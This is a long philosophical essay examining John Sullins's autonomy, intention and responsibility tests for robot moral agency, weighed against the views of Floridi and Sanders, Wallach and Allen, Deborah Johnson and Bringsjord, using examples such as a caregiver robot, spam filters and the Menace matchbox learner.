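# John P. Sullins and the critics of attributing moral agency to machines

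## Sullins's three tests for a robot's moral agency

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong. A nurse who neglects a patient does wrong, but a roof tile that falls on the patient only causes harm. Philosophers disagree on whether a moral agent must also be open to blame. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong or benefit, and which therefore deserves moral consideration. Newborn babies are moral patients, though nobody thinks they can do wrong. A person, in this debate, is a being with the full standing of a human adult. Since human adults are all three, it is natural to assume that only a person could be a moral agent.

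In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006), the philosopher John P. Sullins rejected that assumption. He argued that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person if its behaviour passes three tests, for autonomy, intention and responsibility. Sullins was then an assistant professor at Sonoma State University in California, whose profile of him lists a doctorate in philosophy, computers and cognitive science and the 2011 Herbert A. Simon Award for research in computing and philosophy. The article appeared in a special issue of the *International Review of Information Ethics* on robotics. In *On IRIE Vol. 6*, the journal's editors, Capurro, Hausmanninger and colleagues (2006), reported that their spam filter had wrongly blocked some of the contributions without alerting anyone, and they wondered whether such software could count as a moral agent.

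*When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* appeared as a journal article in 2006 and, in revised form, as chapter 9 of the 2011 Cambridge University Press collection *Machine Ethics*. Sullins's manuscript on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, is almost certainly the revised version, because it gives his later rank of associate professor and cites works from 2008 and 2009. The three tests are almost word for word the same in both versions, and most of the changes elsewhere are small. In the revision, Sullins calls the tool view of robots "simplistic" instead of "anaemic" and adds a short reply to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had complained that Sullins's position complicates the assignment of responsibility.

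### The tool view and the guide dog

A nurse has moral duties towards patients, and Sullins asks what happens to those duties if a robot takes over the job. One answer is that the situation only seems moral because the robot has a humanoid shape or clever programming. Another is that the situation is only partly moral, because the robot lacks something that full moral agents have. Sullins defends a third answer, that such situations are new but morally real.

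This puts Sullins at odds with the usual model in the ethics of technology, which has a user, a tool and a victim. If a man hits someone with a hammer, we blame the man. On the same model, the people who design or use a robot get all the praise and blame for what it does, and the robot is at best an instrument of their moral interests.

Sullins's counterexample is the guide dog. Humans have bred dogs for their own purposes for millennia, so a guide dog is a piece of technology if technology means manipulating nature to human ends. Yet people praise the dog as well as the trainer's skill and sacrifice, and they do not treat a hammer that way. Sullins offers two justifications for praising the dog. The less controversial is that something that performs its function well has a moral value equal to that of the actions it makes possible. The more contentious is that the dog has wants and a well-being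 of its own, which give it a claim to moral rights and "possibly some meagre moral responsibilities".

Neither justification helps him much with robots. The appeal to function applies equally to a white cane, which is a tool. The appeal to wants and well-being relies on the respect in which robots seem least like dogs. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, argue that animal analogies mislead about both the moral status of robots and legal liability for them, chiefly because animals suffer and robots do not. John Danaher (2019), in *Are robots like animals?*, replies that nobody has direct access to suffering in dogs or in robots, so we have to judge each case by behaviour. He also doubts the contrast between natural dogs and artificial robots, because domestic dogs are the product of many generations of selective breeding.

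Danaher's reply has some force, but it supports the case for robots as moral patients. The analogy has a different weakness as an argument for moral agency because, as Danaher mentions in passing, people do not generally think that animals can identify and respond to moral reasons. If the guide dog is not a moral agent, a robot does not become one by resembling it. The dog does show that something can serve human purposes by design and still be more than an instrument, but the rest of the case for a robot's moral agency has to rest on the three tests.

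### Which robots are candidates

Sullins first sets aside telerobots, which a human operates from a distance. His examples in 2006 were NASA's Mars rovers, deep-sea exploration robots and the Predator drone. The operator supplies the intelligence and the moral reasoning, so the tool view is right about telerobots. Autonomous robots make at least some of the major decisions about their actions using their own programming. Even a robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, because it works out its own route across the floor.

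He compares the programmers of such a machine to parents, who influence a child's moral decisions without being their only cause. The programmers remain "somewhat responsible". The robot is at most one more agent in a community that also includes its programmers, builders, marketers and users.

Other philosophers had proposed different standards for moral agency. Daniel Dennett thought that a machine might one day be guilty of murder, but only if it had beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires, which no machine of the time had. Selmer Bringsjord thought that no programmed machine could ever be a moral agent. Joseph Emile Nadeau held that only a being that runs on a strictly logical theorem prover acts freely, so robots of that kind would be the first moral agents on Earth, and humans are not moral agents. Sullins builds instead on Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who define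 agency without reference to a mind. He takes from them the idea of a level of abstraction, which is the set of observable features chosen to describe a system. Even a human being shows only mechanical motion when described at a low enough level, but makes choices when described at the everyday level. Sullins wants his three questions asked from "a reasonable level of abstraction".

### The three tests

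To pass the test of **autonomy**, a robot must be significantly independent of its programmers, operators and users. Sullins uses the term in the engineering sense, meaning that no user or other agent has the machine under "direct control". The robot must not be a telerobot, even temporarily, so a drone that can fly itself fails the test while a pilot is controlling it. The test does not require free will. Sullins doubts that even humans have radical autonomy, so he does not require it of robots.

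Above this minimum, autonomy is a matter of degree. A machine that is good at achieving its goals has what Sullins calls effective autonomy, and the more it has, the more agency observers can ascribe to it. If several machines work together, the question of agency applies to the group, as it does when people act together. Bacteria, ecosystems and computer viruses also operate without anyone controlling them, but he does not want to call them responsible moral agents for that reason alone. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) still uses roughly this engineering sense of autonomy in one of its ten proposed criteria for artificial moral agents in the era of language models. The criterion is an ability to do morally weighty tasks without constant human oversight, and the paper adds that this does not imply free will or genuine understanding.

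The test of **intention** requires the robot's behaviour to be so complex that an observer "is forced to rely on standard folk psychological notions" of an intention to do good or harm. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they want and believe. The robot's actions must look deliberate and calculated, whether or not a mental state lies behind them, so the test detects an intention that observers ascribe to the robot.

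The intention test depends mostly on the word "forced". The journal's spam filter passes the autonomy test, since nobody was steering it when it blocked the submissions. But it fails the intention test, because we can fully explain the blocked emails by saying that the filter put them in the wrong category, and nobody is forced to add that it meant any harm. In harder cases, the result depends on who is explaining the robot's behavior. An engineer with the source code and plenty of time may never need to mention intentions, while someone who lives with the same robot may have no other way to predict what it will do. Presumably the word "reasonable" is meant to settle whose explanation counts, but Sullins gives no rule for applying it.

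He defends the test by saying that intentionality in the strongest sense is impossible to prove even in humans. That is a good reason not to demand proof from robots, but a weaker reason to drop the requirement, because a concept can have conditions that are hard to verify. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, raises another doubt, using a distinction from the philosopher Powers. A system has external intentionality if explanations in terms of intentions work well for it, and internal intentionality if it also has a state inside it that makes those explanations work. Sullins requires only the external kind. But Gudmunsen points out that most theories tie the internal kind to an agent's history, constitution or structure, all of which people can investigate. Observers may therefore be able to look beyond appearances. Keshet (2026) does so in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, which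 denies that language models are moral agents partly because their apparent intentionality is derived and not intrinsic.

Sullins also requires "a comparable level of personal intentionality and free will" between all the agents at the level where they interact. When one of them is an adult human, this condition is far more demanding than the rest of the passage suggests. An owner might have to describe a robot's behaviour in terms of what it wants, even though that behaviour shows a much narrower range of intentions than the owner's does.

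**Responsibility.** The robot's behaviour must make sense only if we assume that it has a responsibility to another moral agent. Sullins means role responsibility, a duty to someone that comes with a social role, such as a nurse's duty to her patients. The test does not depend on whether anyone could fairly blame the robot if things went wrong. The robot must fill the role and also behave as if it believed in the duty. An infusion pump has an important job in a hospital, but we can explain everything it does without supposing that it believes it owes anyone anything. The robot's belief may be "merely apparent", so long as it, or the program that stands in for it, motivates the machine in solving moral problems.

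Read literally, the condition covers only a responsibility to another moral agent. Some of the people who most need care, such as infants and people with advanced dementia, may not be moral agents. Sullins surely means to include them, since his own example is a duty to care for patients, so "moral patient" would have been a better term.

### The robot caregiver

Sullins applies all three tests to a robot that looks after the elderly. He reasons that a human nurse is certainly a moral agent, and that a machine carrying out the same duties will be one too if it is autonomous, behaves intentionally, and has programming complex enough that "it understands its role" in the health care system's responsibility towards the patient. In 2006 he added that no such machine was available.

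Sullins does not describe the robot at work, but suppose that a resident of a care home refuses her evening tablets. The robot leaves, comes back twenty minutes later with a glass of the juice she likes, and calls the doctor when she refuses again. If a nurse in another room was steering the robot, it fails the autonomy test and the credit is hers. If nobody was, the intention test is whether one can explain the juice and the phone call without saying that the robot was trying to get the resident to take her medicine. A fixed script of "wait, offer juice, call" would explain them. Ascribing that intention to the robot becomes hard to avoid only when it does something different but equally apt for each of several other residents. For the responsibility test, suppose that a visitor in the same room has forgotten his own tablets, and the robot mentions it to him only once. That difference makes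 sense if the robot has a duty to the resident that it does not have to the visitor, and it is difficult to explain otherwise.

Sullins thinks that a machine that passes all three tests has moral rights as well as responsibilities, whether or not it is a person, and that humans must grant it that status as soon as it deserves it. He allows that such robots might one day surpass humans in moral status if they had clearer intentions and a finer sense of responsibility.

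Sullins holds that a less capable machine that still has autonomy and intentionality deserves moral consideration, so people need a good reason to destroy it or inhibit its actions. They need not treat it as an equal, and they should not use it as if it were a full moral agent. He compares robots in police work and war, which he expected long before full moral agents, to guard dogs. The main moral question is whether to own and operate such a robot at all, and most of the praise or blame for what it does belongs to its owners and operators, which is close to the tool view.

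Sullins moves from partial agency to moral consideration without giving the argument this step needs. Moral consideration is owed to moral patients, for whom things can go well or badly, but his tests measure only what a machine does. A robot could act very independently and still not be harmed when somebody switches it off.

### Inconsistencies, and a reading by degrees

Sullins twice writes as if one test were enough. In the passage on autonomy, he says that when a machine's agency causes moral good or harm, "we can say the machine has moral agency". In the passage on intention, he says that a machine whose harmful or helpful actions seem deliberate "is a moral agent". Both sentences conflict with his introduction to the tests, which requires a yes to all three questions. The introduction should take precedence, because he says a few lines after the first of these sentences that autonomy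 is not sufficient, and the caregiver has to meet every condition. The two sentences look like careless drafting, although they remained after the revision.

Sullins is less clear about whether the robots of 2006 were moral agents. He sets out to show that robots can be moral agents even at the "humble level" of the technology at the time, and he concludes that modest existing robots are moral agents "of a sort". In between, however, he says that the robot caregiver that would qualify does not exist.

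The word "understands" can be read in two ways. If the caregiver must really understand its role, the test requires something like a mind as well as the right behaviour, though Sullins has said a mind is unnecessary. If apparent understanding is enough, the word adds nothing to the requirement that the robot behave as though it had a duty. The second reading fits the rest of the article better, since he writes of "beliefs, or programs" as though either would do. His later work may require more. Sullins (2023) returned to elder care in a talk on social robots whose inner dialogue their users can follow. According to an abstract on the same line of research from Sonoma State University, machines with practical wisdom "need to be conscious of their situation". That may mean only that they must be well informed about it, but in 2006 he had listed consciousness among the "somewhat philosophically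 dubious entities" that people invoke to make humans special.

Sullins is most charitably read as saying that moral agency comes in degrees. On this reading, the robots of 2006 had a little of it, the guard-dog machines would have more, and the caregiver would have enough to count as a full moral agent. Much of the wording supports this: effective autonomy grows with skill, some machines are "partially capable" of moral decisions, and others are "robust" or "full" agents. The revision also supports it, since the 2006 article calls the robot a possible location for moral agency and Sullins's later text refers instead to "a certain amount of moral agency".

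Asaro (2006) proposed a similar idea in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, published in the same issue of the journal. He described a continuum from amoral machines to fully autonomous moral agents, and pointed out that society already treats children as something in between. He was more cautious about the top of the scale, where consciousness or the ability to feel pain might turn out to be necessary. He also warned that calling robots moral agents too soon could let people escape responsibility for what they do through them.

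Reading Sullins this way removes the contradiction about the robots of 2006, but it leaves him without a threshold for full agency, which brings rights and duties. He does not say how much autonomy or how complex an intention it requires. He also measures agency on two scales. Sometimes a robot is more of an agent because it can do more. In his conclusion, though, a robot is a robust agent if it looks autonomous "from many points of view", and the robots of 2006 fall short because they look like agents only at some levels of abstraction. A very capable robot whose engineers can trace its every move would rank high on the first scale and lower on the second. Judging how much of an agent it is requires knowing which levels of abstraction count, and for that Sullins relies on Floridi and Sanders.

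## Agency without a mind in Floridi and Sanders, and in Wallach and Allen

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) set out to describe moral agency without relying on free will or mental states. They called this "mind-less morality" and meant it to let philosophers discuss the good and evil that software causes without first settling what a mind is. The levels of abstraction that Sullins borrows from them come from computer science, where a formal description of a program omits whatever does not matter for the purpose of the description.

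### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders explain levels of abstraction with an example in which three people discuss an unnamed object. Anne, a collector, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who likes to tinker, says the engine is not the original one. Carole, an economist, says the spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car, though it could be a motorcycle or a plane. Each describes the object by the features that matter to them, which Floridi and Sanders call observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of possible values, together with a statement of what it stands for. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. A buyer who wants to know everything that Anne and Ben know needs a lower, or more concrete, level than either of theirs.

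Anything that changes can be described as a set of states, with rules for moving from one state to the next. Whether a change seems to come from inside or outside depends on the level of abstraction, meaning which features are observed. If you can observe a car's speed but not its accelerator pedal, the car seems to speed up by itself.

A system is an agent at a given level if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at that level. It is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if its experience can change the rules by which it moves between states. All three properties must be visible in the chosen observables. A rock does not interact with anything in thirty seconds of video, but it would count as interactive in a record long enough to show erosion.

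### The matchbox machine

Their main worked example is Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to learn noughts and crosses. Each of the roughly 300 positions Menace can face on its turn has its own matchbox, which holds coloured beads that stand for the legal moves. To make a move, the operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead picked from each box. After a draw, the operator adds one more bead of the same colour to each of those boxes, and after a win, three more. Moves that turned out well therefore become more likely, and after enough games Menace never loses.

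Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and make moves that the position on the board does not dictate. At this level it is interactive and autonomous, but one game cannot show that it learns, so it is not an agent. Someone who watches a long series of games sees the results improve and can infer that the rule behind the moves is changing, so at this level Menace is an agent. Someone who can also look inside the boxes sees that the rule has been the same all along: draw a bead, then add or remove beads according to the result. Only the contents of the boxes have changed. At this level Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

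Menace therefore becomes an agent when the observer has more information about it, but stops being one when the observer has still more. Floridi and Sanders accept this and apply it to software. People who use commercial programs usually cannot read the code, so the appropriate level for those programs hides it, and at that level a program that learns is an agent. An odd consequence is that by publishing the source code, a company could end its product's agency, at least for anyone who reads code.

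Their verdict on the open boxes is also hard to reconcile with their definition. When they introduce adaptability, they remark that a system may count as adaptable because its rules are visibly stored in its state, which it can change. Menace with its boxes open looks like that kind of system. Its agency then depends on whether we classify the beads as part of the rule or part of the state, which is only a choice about how to describe it.

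### H, W and the security camera

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a moral agent if it is capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil, whatever the agent intended. They imagine two attendants, H and W, seen through a hospital's security camera. Both record facts about a patient's health, adjust the temperature without being prompted, and revise their procedures after treatments succeed or fail. Then H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is an artificial agent, but the camera does not show which. Floridi and Sanders argue that if viewers cannot tell which one is human, both are moral agents.

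This will not persuade anyone who thinks that moral agency requires a mind, because the camera does not show whether either attendant has one. The argument therefore depends on how Floridi and Sanders answer people who say that something is missing. If the objection is that goals are missing, they reply that we can add goal-directed behaviour to the observables, and both attendants will show it. If the objection concerns intentional states, they reply that nobody has guaranteed access to those even in humans, and that they matter only when we ask whether an agent is to blame. If it concerns freedom, they reply that artificial agents are already free in the sense that they are not deterministic, and that they could have acted differently had they chosen differently.

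The answer about freedom is the weakest. Menace is not deterministic, because its operator draws beads at random, but few people would say that it chooses its moves. Selmer Bringsjord made this point with a laboratory robot called PERI, which either holds a globe or drops it, depending on its program. As Sullins reports the argument, a random factor in the program would let PERI surprise its programmers without making it free. Sullins replies that upbringing and culture program humans too, but this does not show that a machine acting at random makes choices.

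### Accountability without blame

Floridi and Sanders take most seriously the objection that an artificial agent cannot be responsible for what it does. They agree that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame one. But they separate blameworthiness from accountability, which requires only that the agent be the source of the good or evil. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid both, so he is accountable but not to blame. Search-and-rescue dogs save lives, although they treat the search as a game. Parents correct small children long before they hold them responsible.

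These examples show that moral assessment does not have to end in blame. They are less convincing as evidence that a machine can do wrong, because Oedipus, the children and even the dogs have their own wants and purposes. A falling roof tile is also a source of harm, and on this account an artificial agent differs from the tile only in that it interacts, changes by itself and adapts. The account includes no further argument against the view that such an agent is just a very complicated tile.

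Floridi and Sanders use a threshold to define whether an agent is good or evil. A formula turns the observables into a number, and people use their ethical judgement to set a limit on it, called the tolerance. The agent is morally good if the number never goes over the limit, and evil if some action takes it over. For a futuristic hospital thermostat that adjusts its own way of working, the number could be the distance between the patients' actual well-being and the well-being they want. Floridi and Sanders also argue that if a company sold Menace as the opponent in a computer game, it would be unethical for Menace to keep losing after a fair period of learning, since the game would be too easy and might fail in the market. Most people would call that a defective product. In both cases, humans make the ethical judgement when they choose the tolerance.

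An agent that breaks the threshold faces maintenance, isolation from the network or, at worst, deletion without a backup. Antivirus programs already offer users much the same options. The practical reason for judging software directly is that it can be impossible to find one human accountable for what it does, because so many people and components go into it, including code that other programs generate.

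### What Sullins keeps and what he changes

Sullins says that his views build on this position, but he changes most of it, including the meaning of autonomy. He counts a machine as autonomous if nobody is steering it, so an ordinary thermostat passes his test once somebody has set it. It fails Floridi and Sanders's test because it changes only when the temperature does. A drone with a pilot at the controls fails Sullins's test, but it could pass theirs at a level of abstraction that shows it changing state without a signal from the pilot.

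Sullins takes interactivity for granted. He mentions adaptability when he summarises Floridi and Sanders's view, but leaves it out of his own three tests without explaining why. A robot caregiver that never learned anything could therefore, in principle, pass all three. The omission may not matter much, because a machine would probably have to learn before its behaviour became varied enough that people had to talk about its intentions.

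Sullins agrees with Floridi and Sanders that moral agency does not require real intentional states, but his main addition is that the robot must appear to have them. Floridi and Sanders concede that they would not blame an artificial agent at all. His responsibility test does not contradict this, because it concerns the duties of a role. He does go beyond them when he writes that if several machines form an autonomous group, the praise or blame belongs to the group. He also gives a qualifying robot duties and rights, whereas they propose maintaining or deleting it.

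Floridi and Sanders could have supplied the step from moral agency to moral consideration that Sullins leaves out. They hold that artificial agents can be moral patients as well as moral agents, and Floridi thinks that all moral agents are also moral patients. But they give moral standing to information entities in general, so a robot would share that standing with many things that nobody would credit with the rights Sullins has in mind.

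The two accounts give different verdicts on a learning email filter. Suppose the filter learns from the messages its user marks as junk and is allowed to misfile one message in a hundred. One month it misfiles three in a hundred, including a letter about a hospital appointment, which the user then misses. For Floridi and Sanders, the filter is an agent to a user who cannot see its algorithm. It is a moral agent because people value their email, and a bad one because it has exceeded the limit. It is accountable for the missed appointment, but nobody should scold it. The remedy is to retrain or delete it.

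Under Sullins's tests, the filter is autonomous, but we would not ascribe an intention to it, for the same reason as with the journal's spam filter. Its learning only adds a step to the explanation, which is that the letter resembled messages the user had thrown away before. The filter might begin to pass the test of intention if it held back an abusive message on the morning of the user's exam and released it in the afternoon, and if it did equally apt things for other people in other situations. Being software would not count against it, since Sullins says that his argument extends to software bots. His verdict on the ordinary filter seems better, because calling the filter evil adds nothing to saying that it makes too many mistakes.

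### The observer who can read the code

Sullins still faces the problem of the open matchboxes, because a robot can pass his intention test for the people who live with it and fail it for an engineer who reads the code. This matters because Sullins attaches rights to moral agency, and a robot should not lose its rights when someone develops a better tool for inspecting its code. The disagreement would be tolerable if "moral agent" were just a convenient description.

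Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, argue against Floridi and Sanders by distinguishing the user's level of abstraction from the designer's. They picture an artificial agent as controlled by a table. If the agent cannot modify its table, it differs from a human being at the designer's level. A user might never notice the difference, because an agent whose fixed table had an entry for every possible history of inputs would appear to be learning. They conclude that an agent with a fixed table is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They also consider an agent that can rewrite its whole table and has its own versions of learning and intentionality, which they mark with asterisks. They argue that the designer retains strong moral responsibility even for this agent.

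Floridi and Sanders could accept what Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude about the agent that rewrites its table, because a machine's accountability does not cancel anyone's blameworthiness. Sullins could accept it too, since he thinks programmers remain partly responsible. The conclusion about the fixed table threatens both accounts if the designer's level is the one that counts.

Floridi thinks that levels can be ranked by how well they serve the purpose of the model, for instance by how much they explain and how well they fit the data. This is his answer to the general charge of relativism, but it does not help much against the argument from the designer's level, because that level is usually more informative than the user's. His requirement that the right level must let human beings count as moral agents is a better answer. A complete description of a nurse's neurons would leave out her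 agency, just as the open boxes leave out Menace's. If we judge the nurse by what her colleagues can observe, it seems fair to judge the robot in the same way.

Sullins could say something similar. He asks for comparable intentionality "at the level of the interaction between the agents involved", which suggests that the observers who count are the patients and colleagues who deal with the robot. But these observers are easily misled. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about his work on machine ethics, Allen warns that if Kismet, a robot that displays emotions, looks sad when a person looks sad, that person may assume more empathy than exists. A designer who knows that the robot has less empathy than it appears to have is not looking at it from the wrong level. The level of everyday interaction is a sensible place to explain what a robot does, but it is too unreliable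 a basis for granting the robot rights.

### Wallach and Allen's scale

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind, wrote *Moral Machines* (2009) to address the more practical question of how to make the machines that engineers were already building behave better. They rate machines on two dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. As Allen explains it, a machine has operational morality when its designers have largely decided in advance what it should do. This works in closed environments, where the machine has few options and the designers can anticipate most situations. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* describes this stage as growing out of engineers' ordinary concern with safety.

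A machine with functional morality must itself detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and choose accordingly. The full moral agency of human beings is at the top of the scale. Allen says that none of these boundaries is sharp, and that it is an open question whether there is any limit to what machines can do. According to an article in Philosophy Now, machines will need functional morality once their designers can no longer predict how they will respond to new inputs. At roughly that point, designers are also no longer better than users at explaining what a machine does.

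A machine can be high on one dimension and low on the other. An autopilot flies the plane without much help, but it is sensitive to very few ethical values. A program that only advised doctors on ethical dilemmas would be the reverse. The email filter would have operational morality at most, because it counts errors but cannot recognise that losing a hospital letter is worse than losing an advertisement.

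According to *Moral Machines*, moral agents "monitor and regulate their behavior" in light of the harms they may cause or the duties they may neglect. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews approves of this wording because it does not require full consciousness. The wording also brings Wallach and Allen close to Sullins's responsibility test, but Sullins asks whether observers have to assume that the robot has a sense of duty, while functional morality requires some built-in capacity for moral reasoning. A programmer who reads the code should be able to find that capacity, so reading the code can confirm the robot's status as a moral agent on Wallach and Allen's account, whereas it threatens that status on Sullins's.

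Wallach and Allen can do this because they claim less for the machine. Beavers, in his review of *Moral Machines* for Philosophy Now, quotes their view that "functional equivalence of behavior is all that can possibly matter" for the practical work of design. Allen is less concerned with whether a machine is "really" making decisions than with whether it can weigh the ethically relevant factors. The book leaves rights and accountability to a speculative final chapter. In a published talk, Wallach (2010) read out some of the book's invented headlines, including one about robots marching on Washington to demand their civil rights.

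Sullins appears to have played little or no part in the book. Neither review mentions him, and Allen does not bring him up when the interviewer asks about consciousness, understanding and free will. That would not be surprising, since Sullins's three tests are meant to answer the question that Wallach and Allen put aside. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews nevertheless makes a comparison very like Sullins's guard dogs. He or she complains that the book stresses autonomy over simpler safeguards, such as keeping robots away from people, and takes human morality too readily as its model. The reviewer suggests that, for the foreseeable future, a better guide is our experience with dogs, which can be trusted to follow some rules under some temptations while their owners remain responsible for them.

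## Johnson's objection that machines have no intentions of their own

In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson argues that computers never act by themselves, because they always act together with the people who designed them and the people who use them. This is a stronger claim than saying that people are responsible for computers as owners are for their dogs, since a dog does act by itself. Johnson's paper came out in the same year as Sullins's article and does not mention him. She opposes both philosophers who call computers moral agents and those who think that moral assessment applies only to a computer's users.

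### The condition that computers fail

Johnson takes her account of agency from the philosophy of action. Only actions are open to moral evaluation, and reflexes and sneezes are not actions. Behaviour is an action if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which is an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
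3. The internal state causes this outward event and directs it rationally at some state of the world.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect is on a moral patient, whom it can harm or help.

Johnson grants that computers meet the last four conditions. If a computer sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine, its internal workings have caused an outward event that harms a patient. She thinks computers fail the first condition because their internal states are not mental states. Even if we could count them as mental, she argues, none would be an intending to act, because that state arises from an agent's freedom.

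Johnson uses an example to explain what an intending to act adds to beliefs and desires. Two men, John and Jack, have identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both believe she is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her, and can see a gun. John picks it up and shoots her, and Jack does nothing. According to Johnson, John formed an intending to act and Jack did not. She attributes this difference to their freedom, since John chose to shoot.

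The example makes it plausible that deciding is more than believing and wanting, but it is less clear that a machine could not decide. Some planning software already stores its goals separately from the plan it has selected, so two copies with the same information and goals could differ in whether they had committed to a plan. To exclude these machines, Johnson must also claim that John's decision came from a freedom they lack. The example does not establish this, because Jack may simply be more timid than John.

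### The landmine and the worm

Johnson denies that computers can intend to act, but she says they have intentionality, meaning that their designers have set them up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. A search engine, for example, turns the words a user types into a list of results because someone designed it to, even if the programmer never specified that particular list. The designer puts the intentionality into the machine, and the user activates it by providing input. A stick also responds predictably when someone swings it, but it lacks this intentionality because nobody designed it. Johnson therefore calls computers "moral entities", which belong to the moral world without being moral agents. When someone acts with a computer, she wants moral evaluation to cover the designer, the machine and the user.

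Johnson's simplest case is a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle. Many years later, it kills a child who steps on it. Nobody is controlling the mine at that moment, so it would pass Sullins's test of autonomy, though not his other two. Johnson thinks it is a mistake to call the mine autonomous even in this limited sense. The designers and soldiers did not intend to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded.

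Johnson then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each one. The program learns which technique works best on each kind of machine, and eventually neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She reaches the same verdict as for the landmine, since "even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn". The designer and the user are not excused by their ignorance, because they took a risk when they made and released a program whose effects they could not foresee.

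Johnson seems right that the designer and the user are responsible, and Grodzinsky and colleagues say much the same about the designers of agents that can rewrite their own rules. But this does not settle whether the program is an agent too. Someone who trains a teenager to burgle houses is responsible for the burglaries, and so is the teenager. A human's responsibility rules out the program's agency only if there is some other reason to think the program cannot share that responsibility. Johnson's reason is again that the program has no freedom.

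### Looking at the machine alone

Johnson also objects to how Floridi and Sanders use levels of abstraction, which are sets of observable features. They allow that any level may be useful for some purpose. She replies that levels that separate a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it, and from the social practices it belongs to, are irrelevant to whether computers are moral agents. She says we have to abstract a computer from the activities that give it a function even to pick it out as a single object.

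Floridi and Sanders's hospital camera illustrates Johnson's worry. It shows two attendants looking after a patient, but not the company that built one of them or the manager who put it on the ward. Grodzinsky and colleagues would examine the artificial attendant's inner workings, while Johnson would examine the people and organizations around it. But a wider view would also include the human attendant's training, employer and instructions, and she would still be a moral agent. Widening the view identifies more people to hold responsible without removing an attendant's own agency.

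Johnson and Miller's *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008) develops the point into a direct reply to Floridi and Sanders. It argues that the meaning of a new technology is open at first, and that designers, buyers and other groups gradually settle it. Johnson and Miller therefore think that whether computers are moral agents is for people to decide, and that philosophers are wrong to treat it as a fact to be discovered. They think it better to ask how people should understand computers that behave independently. They recommend not calling these computers artificial moral agents, because the name draws attention away from the humans who are responsible for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Joanna Bryson also treats the matter as a choice. She accepts that people might be able to build machines with the capacities for moral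 agency, but sees no coherent reason to do it.

This position is more modest than the one Johnson took in 2006. If it is up to us what to make of these machines, we may have good reasons not to treat them as moral agents, but it is hard to see how it could be impossible for them to be moral agents.

### Ascribed intention and the robot PERI

A robot passes Sullins's second test as long as observers have to ascribe an intention to it. Johnson does not discuss this test, but she thinks people speak metaphorically when they talk "as if" a computer's internal states were like a person's mental states. In her view, stretching the word "mental" to cover computers blurs the idea of moral agency, and a computer does not become a new kind of moral being by modelling moral thought. On this view, Sullins's robot caregiver does not intend anything when it fetches juice for a resident who has refused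 her tablets, even if the staff cannot describe what it does without ascribing an intention to it.

Sullins could answer that ordinary metaphors can be replaced with literal descriptions. For example, we can restate "the sun goes down" in terms of the Earth's rotation. If the staff can't do the same with what they say about the robot, they have some reason to take their words literally. But the strength of that reason depends on how well they understand the robot, and an engineer may well be able to give a literal description where they can't.

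Selmer Bringsjord's argument from the robot PERI is related to Johnson's but simpler. In the demonstration with the globe, holding it counts as the good act and dropping it as the bad one, but PERI's programmers settle which it does. Simon (2020), in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, describes a second demonstration, in which PERI does whatever a theorem prover shows to be advisable. Humans built the prover, so Bringsjord concludes that they are still in charge. (Nadeau, for whom a theorem prover is what makes a being free, would have drawn the opposite conclusion.)

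Sullins replies that upbringing programs people too. If Bringsjord is right, he says, we are not moral agents either. He therefore considers robust free will a "red herring" and is reluctant to make it a condition of moral agency.

Simon objects that nobody chooses a child's genes as a programmer chooses a robot's instructions. This is a real difference, but it is doubtful that it matters. If parents could select every one of a child's genes, nobody would conclude that the child would grow up unable to do wrong. Simon adds that twin studies show how much of human behaviour comes from genes and not from upbringing. This does not help her, since people do not choose their own genes any more than their own upbringing.

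Sullins's reply therefore works fairly well against the claim that a robot cannot be a moral agent because someone else made it what it is. It does not answer Johnson, who can agree that upbringing shapes people and still say they are free. John and Jack could have had the same upbringing as well as the same beliefs. Sullins would have to add that people would still be moral agents if they turned out to lack this freedom. Many philosophers believe something like that, but Johnson denies it, because she thinks morality and accountability make sense only if human behaviour is not fully determined.

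Bringsjord's remark that a random factor would not make PERI free is a greater problem for Johnson. If he is right, the absence of determinism alone does not make John free either. To be free, his choice must be something other than the result of prior causes or luck. Johnson admits that this aspect of human agency is "somewhat mysterious", so she has no clear account of what machines lack.

### From "no way of knowing" to "never"

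Johnson accepts that some computers may not be deterministic either, and gives neural networks as the usual example. She first says that such machines are not free in the way humans are, then that it may be more accurate to say "we have no way of knowing" whether their indeterminism is, or ever will be, like ours in the morally relevant respect. Yet she concludes that computers "are not and can never be (autonomous, independent) moral agents". If we cannot know whether machines could have the right kind of freedom, we should say that we do not know whether they could be moral agents.

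Perhaps the words in brackets are meant to support the conclusion. Johnson often says that computers are not moral agents "alone" or "by themselves", and every computer does depend on people who made it and put it to use. But if that is all she means, Sullins can agree, since he places robots in a community of agents that includes their programmers and users, and nurses are moral agents even though they do not work alone either.

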